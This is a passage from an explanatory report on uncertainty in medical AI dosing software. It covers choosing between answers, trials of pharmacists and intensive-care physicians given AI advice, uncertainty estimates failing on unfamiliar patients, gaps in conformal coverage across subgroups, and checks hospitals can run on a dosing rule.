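3. The highest-scoring alternative replaces the direct answer only if its score is at least 0.02 higher, its standard deviation is at most 0.30 and its score is at least −0.05.
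4. There is one exception. If the second model judges the retrieved passage trustworthy, the method skips this test and uses an answer based on the supplied material.

Suppose the direct answer has an estimated 80% chance of being right, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and an alternative has an estimated 86% chance, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The alternative scores 0.06 − 0.025 = 0.035 and the direct answer scores −0.01, so the method chooses the alternative. If the alternative's standard deviation were 0.30, its score would be −0.015 and the method would keep the direct answer.

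Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 2,377 questions in seven settings: three ordinary exams and four sets with misleading passages or reasoning.

| | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer only | 75.0% | 48.1% |
| Always use the retrieved passage | 56.4% | 21.7% |
| Best vote among the same five answers | 77.2% | 59.8% |
| Strongest rival on average | 78.0% | 54.6% |
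| Default with penalised test | 78.9% | 69.2% |
| Perfect choice among the five answers | 90.9% | 81.3% |

The average gain over the strongest competing method could be due to chance, but the improvement in the worst setting is large. Most of the gain over the direct answer came from abandoning the default. In one run, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.5% on questions about research articles, which the model often could not answer unaided. This rise accounts for more than four-fifths of the average improvement over the direct answer. Removing the exception for trusted passages left the average almost unchanged but lowered the worst result from 68.2% to 63.9% in the same run.

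The method also overturned between 4.0% and 12.9% of the correct direct answers in the four misleading settings. In one of those settings it was less accurate than the default, at 68.2% against 72.9%, a gap of only about four questions. It needs about six model calls per question instead of one, and past questions with known answers to fit the estimates.

A dosing program could use the same structure, with a standard dose as the default. But the effect of the rejected dose would rarely be known, whereas an exam's answer key covers every option.

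### Do people decide better when they see the uncertainty?

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 online participants, who identified objects in photographs, emotions in comments or types of name in sentences. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal prediction set, which was longer when the model was less certain. The lists of three and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often.

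Participants with conformal sets were more accurate than those with lists of three in every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The sets were shorter on average, with 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from seeing uncertainty and how much from having fewer options. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer and so worked like an ordinary recommendation.

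In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than the participants' answers, even when they had the model's help. On the emotion task, the model was right 67.2% of the time. Leaving the final choice to a person therefore made the answers in those two tasks less accurate on average.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) reports a less favourable result from another large online experiment. On easy images, people were no more accurate with prediction sets than with the model's top answer or a fixed-length list, and were sometimes less accurate. The sets helped somewhat on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. People may also use sets in different ways. Hullman and colleagues describe some participants who formed their own view and then checked whether the set contained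 it, and others who considered only the answers in the set. Clinicians in another study used sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial closer to medical work, in which 30 pharmacists checked photographs of filled prescriptions against the correct pill. Each checked 100 prescriptions alone and 100 with help from a neural network. Half the pharmacists, chosen at random, saw only the network's answer on whether the pills matched. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities that the network produced with dropout sampling.

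| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No help | Network's verdict only | Verdict with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prescriptions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Wrong pill, network correctly rejects | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pill, network correctly accepts | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, network wrongly rejects | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The uncertainty display made pharmacists slightly less accurate overall. For every 100 prescriptions, they let through about one fewer wrong pill but rejected about two more right ones. The display is therefore better if dispensing a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary check, as it surely is. But 24% of the prescriptions in the experiment contained the wrong pill, compared with dispensing errors in about 1.5% of real prescriptions, so unnecessary checks would matter much more in a pharmacy. The researchers also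 lowered the network's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% to produce enough errors.

Lester and colleagues emphasise that the display protected against the most dangerous kind of advice, the network's approval of a wrong pill. Pharmacists caught 83.3% of these errors with the display and 76.7% without it. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so these rates represent 25 and 23 of 30 decisions, and the difference could easily be chance.

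### Physicians given safe and unsafe doses

A clinician's value as a safeguard depends on how often she rejects bad doses. The AI Clinician's developers have studied how doctors respond to suggested doses of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors were given written cases on a computer. Seeing the AI's suggestion changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour and the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with doctors who saw no suggestion. Adding an explanation made little difference. The AI suggested a single dose with no range, so the experiment does not show whether doctors would follow its advice less when it was uncertain.

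*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in a more realistic setting, a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each treated six patients. They chose doses, saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI, and chose again. The researchers had invented the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

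Physicians said they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it for 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes physicians who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. The senior colleague would probably have rejected the dose, though the experiment did not test that. Seeing an unsafe recommendation also raised requests for a second opinion from 40% to 57%.

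So physicians relying on their own judgement would have let about one in six extreme doses go ahead, and smaller errors would probably be harder to spot. Stopping 29% of safe recommendations is also a problem. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians behaved as in the simulation, they would stop about 8 unsafe doses and 287 safe ones. Some of those 287 decisions might reflect reasonable disagreement, because nobody knows the best dose in sepsis.

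The explanations also did not seem to help physicians find the errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed eye movements from 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe. They did not clearly look more at the explanations, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues add that the physicians did not look back more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice.

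*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In its experiments, participants could only give or withhold a treatment, and they probably assumed that someone had already validated the AI.

None of these experiments involved real prescriptions, and neither sepsis experiment showed physicians how uncertain the recommended dose was. The Shanghai insulin trial involved real doses, but its system used no measure of uncertainty. No study has yet tested in patients whether showing clinicians a dose's uncertainty leads them to give safer doses. A trial could randomise clinicians to see the same recommended dose with or without its chances of overdose and underdose, and record the doses given and the time taken.

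### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, some clinical decision software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, provided clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on this exemption, since revised, recommended that the software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. It also recommended describing groups of patients in whom the software's performance was untested or highly variable. This information would help a clinician recognise a doubtful case, but it does not include the probability of error for each dose, which Chow's rule requires.

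Regulators ask developers of medical software to state its intended purpose. Festor and colleagues suggest that this statement could restrict some tools to junior doctors who have a senior colleague available. In their simulation, junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. If a tool hands doubtful doses to junior staff at night, they may therefore often pass the decision to whoever is on call.

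## When the uncertainty estimate is itself wrong

Software refers a case to a clinician only when its estimated chance of error is high, so an estimate that is too low prevents the referral. Suppose patient B's clearance has a log-spread of 0.4, but the network estimates 0.1, the same as for patient A. At 75 mg/h, the software then calculates a 0.2% chance of exceeding 20 mg/L when the actual chance is 24%, so it neither lowers the rate nor refers the case.

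More cautious rules do less harm here, but all of them inherit the error.

| Rule for choosing B's rate | Rate if the spread is reported as 0.1 | Actual chance of overdose at that rate | Rate with the true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for 15 mg/L, with a 5% cap on overdose | 75 mg/h | 24% | 52 mg/h |
| Lowest average nine-to-one loss | 66 mg/h | 15% | 45 mg/h |
| Lowest 95% CVaR of that loss | 61 mg/h | 11% | 39 mg/h |

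The 95% CVaR protects against wrong probabilities only up to a factor of 20. With a spread of 0.1, the calculated chance of overdose at 61 mg/h is less than one in a million, but the actual chance is 11%, more than 100,000 times as high.

### Patients unlike the training data

An early test on medical records was encouraging. Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, trained a Bayesian neural network to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They left 7,821 newborns out of the training data, replaced the newborns' obvious identifying features, such as age and weight, with the averages of the other patients, and then ran the network on them. Its uncertainty was about 230% higher for the newborns on average, and 130% higher for an ethnic minority also left out of training.

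They also proved that if the network's draws for one patient disagree strongly, their average can't be extreme. For example, if the draws have a variance of 0.16, their average must lie between 20% and 80%. The converse doesn't hold, because the draws can agree closely on a wrong answer when the approximation to the posterior is poor.

Uncertainty that is higher on average for newborns may still fail to pick out individual patients, or groups less unusual than newborns. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested both with many methods, including dropout sampling, Bayesian networks and three kinds of ensemble. The networks used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict deaths, with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 from a database of several US hospitals. The measure was the AUC, here the probability that an unfamiliar patient gets a higher uncertainty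 than a familiar one.

| Source of unfamiliar patients | Result |
|---|---|
| One recorded feature multiplied by 10 to 10,000 | Most networks became more confident, with an AUC below 0.5 |
| A group left out of training, such as people with kidney failure or epilepsy | No method worked reliably except on newborns |
| The other database | A few networks did well in one direction but not in the other |

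Hospitals commonly produce similarly corrupted values by sending a lab result in the wrong unit. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has a value 88 times as large in micromoles per litre as in milligrams per decilitre, so a hospital that sends micromoles to a model expecting milligrams multiplies the feature by 88. Ulmer and colleagues explain that a classifier draws a boundary between patients likely to die and patients likely to survive, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary, even where there were no training patients. An extremely large value puts the patient very far from the boundary, so the classifier's confidence is high even though the input is wrong.

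Simple models of how typical a patient's features are did better on corrupted values and on the other database, but they also did poorly on the patient groups. The type of Bayesian neural network that Ruhe and colleagues used also did comparatively well on corrupted values, but its AUC for predicting deaths was only about 0.63, compared with about 0.85 for most of the others. Its uncertainty may therefore have come from learning the task badly.

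Failing to recognise unfamiliar patients doesn't always lead to bad predictions. The networks predicted deaths about as well on the other database as on their own. But when emergency admissions were left out of training, the AUC for predicting deaths among them fell to between 0.71 and 0.74, and the uncertainty estimates identified these patients little better than guessing would.

### Networks that share a mistake

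*Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods for predicting whether a man with prostate cancer would die of it within 13 years: an ensemble of 500 networks, a Bayesian neural network, and a network whose last layer was a Gaussian process. The data came from 7,664 patients in a US screening trial, 536 of whom died of the cancer within that period. All three methods ranked patients about equally well and had the same average calibration error, 0.011.

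The researchers then sorted the patients by estimated epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble and the Bayesian network made better predictions for the patients with higher estimated uncertainty, the reverse of what a doctor would expect. Only the Gaussian-process version assigned higher uncertainty to the patients whose predictions were worse.

Blattmann and colleagues suspect that the training penalty lets the networks disagree when the predicted risk is close to 0 or 100%, because the penalty hardly changes there. Under their approximation, the variance of the log-odds is proportional to 1 / [p(1 − p)], where p is the predicted risk, so it is about 13 times as large at a risk of 2% as at 50%, even with the same amount of data. Where data are sparse, the networks tend to draw similar straight lines between the nearest known patients, so they agree even though few data support their predictions.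 A pessimistic dosing rule that used the networks' disagreement would therefore penalise the wrong doses.

A Gaussian process avoids this error because its uncertainty depends on how far a patient is from the training patients. But it measures distance only in the recorded features. Suppose patient A takes a second drug that halves clearance, and that drug is missing from the record. Patient A still looks typical, and the software still calculates a 0.2% chance of overdose at 75 mg/h, although the concentration will settle near 30 mg/L.

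### Changes in practice, laboratories and records

Verhaeghe and colleagues tested their piperacillin model from Ghent on 15 patients in Groningen, where most patients received 12 g a day instead of 16 g. For patients without an earlier measurement, the gap between nominal and actual coverage averaged 3 percentage points in Ghent and 31 in Groningen. (The article reports twice these figures, on a scale from 0 to 1.) The predictions in Groningen were 31 mg/L too high on average, but the predicted standard deviation rose only from 23.5 to 25.5 mg/L.

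Fifteen patients are too few for exact figures, but the cause is fairly clear. The model had learned which concentrations occur under Ghent's dosing scheme. A conventional pharmacological model, which calculates the concentration from the dose, had a median error of 40% in Groningen, compared with 68% for the trees. Adding an earlier measurement from the same patient roughly halved the gap in coverage. Dosing software is meant to change doses, so it can cause this kind of failure even in the hospital whose data it was trained on.

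A missing measurement can also make the uncertainty estimate wrong. The model's most important input was creatinine clearance, which shows how fast the kidneys filter the blood. When Verhaeghe and colleagues replaced the measured values with estimates from standard formulas, the share of variation the model explained fell from 58% to 41% for patients without an earlier drug level. A spread learned from measured values would be too narrow for these patients when their clearance is only estimated.

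Laboratory errors are harder to notice. Suppose B's clearance is a stable 5 L/h, and a new assay reads 20% low. At 75 mg/h, the assay reports the true concentration of 15 mg/L as 12. The software then estimates a clearance of about 6.25 L/h and raises the rate to 94 mg/h, which brings the true concentration to almost 19. The next test reads 15, which is the target, so more tests with the same assay would only reinforce the wrong estimate. If the clearance estimate is otherwise accurate to about 10%, patients dosed this way have a 26% chance of exceeding 20 mg/L, while the software calculates 0.2%.

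*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows how unreliable uncertainty estimates can become when the population changes. Five models for chronic kidney disease separated patients perfectly on data from their own source but did about as well as chance on a different cohort. The share of conformal prediction sets that contained the true outcome dropped from near the target to between 21% and 25%. The paper presents this as a stress test, not as an estimate of performance in hospitals, and the perfect separation suggests that the original data were unusually easy.

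### What a conformal guarantee averages over

The prediction sets failed because the new patients came from a different population than the held-out patients, which violates exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal prediction. Even when exchangeability holds, coverage is only an average over all patients and can differ widely between groups.

Suppose a hospital uses conformal prediction to find a lower limit for each patient's clearance, with 95% coverage, and sets the infusion rate so that a clearance at the limit would give a drug concentration of exactly 20 mg/L. It expects 50 overdoses among 1,000 patients. Suppose also that the limit holds for 98% of the 900 patients with working kidneys but for only 68% of the 100 with kidney failure. Then 18 patients in the larger group and 32 in the smaller one are overdosed. The total is still 50, so the overall coverage is 95%, and it would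 be 95% even if all 50 overdoses were among the patients with kidney failure.

The same problem can affect rare diagnoses. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that prediction sets for skin images may omit melanoma too often while covering harmless moles more often than the guaranteed rate requires.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Two neural networks predicted biological markers and cognitive scores up to four years ahead, in cohorts of 400 and 658 people. For almost every attribute, the researchers named the group at highest risk before measuring coverage. When the bands were calibrated on everyone together, coverage was more than a percentage point below the target in 44% of the audited cases.

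The shortfall averaged 6.1 points for groups defined by genetic risk or severity of illness. It averaged zero for groups defined by sex, age, education or race, although coverage also fell short for some of them, such as people aged 80 and over. Among patients with more severe dementia in the smaller cohort, a 90% band covered only 82.5% of visits. Their outcomes varied more than other people's, so a band wide enough for the whole population was too narrow for them. Collecting data from more patients in the same proportions would not have changed this.

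### Repairs and their costs

Calibrating each group separately is one possible fix, but it is difficult when groups are small. If a group has n held-out patients and the band extends to the largest error among them, the band covers the next patient with probability n / (n + 1). Nine patients give 90%, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19. With fewer than 19, only an infinitely wide band can guarantee 95%. In the audit by Zhong and colleagues, separate calibration did worse than a common band, falling short in 71% of cases.

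They improved on this by rotating the data, so that nearly every patient could be used for calibration with a network that had not trained on that patient. They also never let a group's band be narrower than the common one. For patients with more severe dementia, coverage at the 95% target rose from 72.5% with separate calibration to 95.0%, but the band was about 1.6 times as wide as the common one. The formal guarantee is also weaker, at roughly 90% for a 95% target. For patients with both severe dementia and a high-risk gene variant, about 12 patients were available for calibration, and coverage stayed near 91%.

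Calibrating for each individual is harder still. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that methods attempting this often produce much larger prediction sets and that their results vary more across random splits of the data.

Reweighting addresses a change in the mix of patients. Suppose 10% of 1,000 held-out patients had kidney failure, but 40% do in a new ward. The hospital gives each held-out patient with kidney failure a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 and each of the others 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67, then takes the threshold from the weighted scores. Because the weights are unequal, the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones. *Conformal Prediction for Dose-Response Models with Continuous Treatments* (2024) uses weighted conformal prediction, which suits dosing because a new dosing rule gives doses in different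 proportions than the doctors in the records did.

Fakour and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Weights based on patients' features correct only for a change in the inputs. They can't help if a new drug interaction alters clearance among patients with the same features, or if the old data contain no patients with kidney failure.

Online adjustment corrects the error rate as results arrive. In a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès, which Zhong and colleagues cite, the software updates the allowed error α after each patient:

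next α = α + γ × (0.05 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when one interval in 20 misses. The method needs no assumption about how the population is changing, but it reacts only after some patients have had the wrong dose. It also controls only the average miss rate over all patients, so patients with kidney failure could still account for most of the misses. And because it compares predictions with the hospital's own measurements, it can't detect an assay that reads low.

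Adjusting a network's confidence on old data does not prepare it for new conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this with satellite images. Adjusting the confidence on clear images barely changed the calibration error on heavily clouded ones, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly. Recalibrating on the original data gave a similar result in the kidney-disease study.

### When the utility is wrong

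A perfectly calibrated network still leads to a bad dose if the utility is wrong. Suppose the software treats overdosing as nine times as bad as underdosing, but the patient has a life-threatening infection and underdosing is three times as bad as overdosing. If the loss is 1 for each mg/h too much and 3 for each mg/h too little, using the wrong ratio raises patient A's average loss from 10 to 29 and patient B's from 46 to 112. The increase is more than three times as large for B, whose dose depends more on this ratio.

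The therapeutic window, which is also part of the utility, rests on assumptions that may not fit the patient. Verhaeghe and colleagues derived their window of 91 to 160 mg/L for total piperacillin from limits of 64 and 112 mg/L for the free drug, assuming that blood proteins bind 30% of it. If they bind only 10% in a patient, a total of 130 mg/L contains 117 mg/L of free drug. The model would score this as a good result, although it is above the toxic limit.

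The lower limit of 91 mg/L assumes bacteria that stop growing only at a piperacillin concentration of 16 mg/L, the least susceptible that doctors would still treat with the drug. If the laboratory finds that the patient's bacteria stop growing at 4 mg/L, the limit drops to 23 mg/L. In the Ghent test data, 99 of 151 concentrations were below the worst-case limit of 91 mg/L. Software that kept using that limit after the laboratory result would raise doses unnecessarily for many patients.

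### Too much caution

An estimate can also be too wide. Suppose patient C has the same median clearance as A and B and a true spread of 0.2, but the network reports 0.5 because it has seen few patients like C. With a 5% cap on the chance of overdose, C then gets 44 mg/h instead of 72. The lower dose reduces the true chance of overdose by only about 5 percentage points, to almost zero, but raises the chance of too little drug from 3% to 74%.

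This kind of error mainly affects patients whom the data represent poorly. Ruhe and colleagues present higher uncertainty for an unfamiliar minority as a useful warning. It is useful if a doctor responds by looking more closely, but if software responds by lowering the dose, members of that minority get less treatment than other patients with the same infection.

A wide uncertainty estimate puts a group missing from the data at a disadvantage even when the estimate is accurate. If nobody knows how patients like C clear the drug, starting low may be the best choice for each of them, but the group as a whole is still worse off because the data left it out. Equal coverage across groups doesn't remove the inequality, because the hospital may achieve it by giving this group wider intervals, and a cautious rule turns wider intervals into lower doses.

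Measuring C's level early would help more than changing the rule. If C's clearance is stable, one measured level reduces the spread to about 0.1, as it did for B, whether the network started from 0.2 or 0.5. A hospital with few tests available could therefore test patients with wide estimates first. Over a longer period, recruiting more patients like C would also improve the first dose.

### Checks on the decision

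A hospital can test a dosing rule directly by comparing the overdoses it predicted with those that occurred.

1. Choose the patient groups and bands of infusion rates before looking at any results. With 20 groups, one will probably look bad by chance.
2. Add up the predicted chances of overdose in each group and band.
3. Measure drug levels in everyone, or in a random sample. If doctors order tests only when they are worried, the observed rate will be too high.
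4. Compare the counts, then do the same for concentrations that are too low.

Suppose the software predicts a 5% chance of overdose for each of the 1,000 patients in the kidney-failure example. The results could look like this:

| | Patients | Predicted overdoses | Observed overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working kidneys, below 60 mg/h | 300 | 15 | 6 |
| Working kidneys, 60 mg/h or more | 600 | 30 | 12 |
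| Kidney failure, below 60 mg/h | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| Kidney failure, 60 mg/h or more | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

The hospital should stop using the software at once for patients with kidney failure, especially at high infusion rates, where 60% of these patients had an overdose. A check by infusion rate alone would show overdoses in 6.8% of all patients below 60 mg/h and 3.9% above it, which looks harmless. An action-conditional guarantee would not be enough here either, because it also groups patients only by infusion rate.

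Small groups limit what such a check can prove. Six overdoses among 40 patients would be strong evidence against a promised rate of 5%, since six or more would occur only about 1% of the time if that rate were correct. Showing that the rate is safe takes more patients, because even with no overdoses, a hospital needs 59 patients to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

If doctors overrode some recommendations, the hospital can still use those patients' data. Provided clearance doesn't depend on the dose, it can calculate each patient's clearance from the measured level, then use that to calculate what the concentration would have been at the recommended rate.

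Researchers calculate the average calibration error by grouping patients by predicted probability and comparing each prediction with the observed frequency. The error in this example is zero because all 1,000 patients have a prediction of 5%, and 5% of them had an overdose. The measure also weights errors by the number of patients affected, so if the predictions were wrong only for the 20 patients with kidney failure at high rates, the average error would be 1.1 percentage points, which most developers would consider excellent.

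Researchers usually measure a network's calibration at the doses that doctors gave in the past. A dosing rule tends to select doses whose risk the network has underestimated, so its recommendations can be overdoses more often than predicted, even if the network was well calibrated on past doses.
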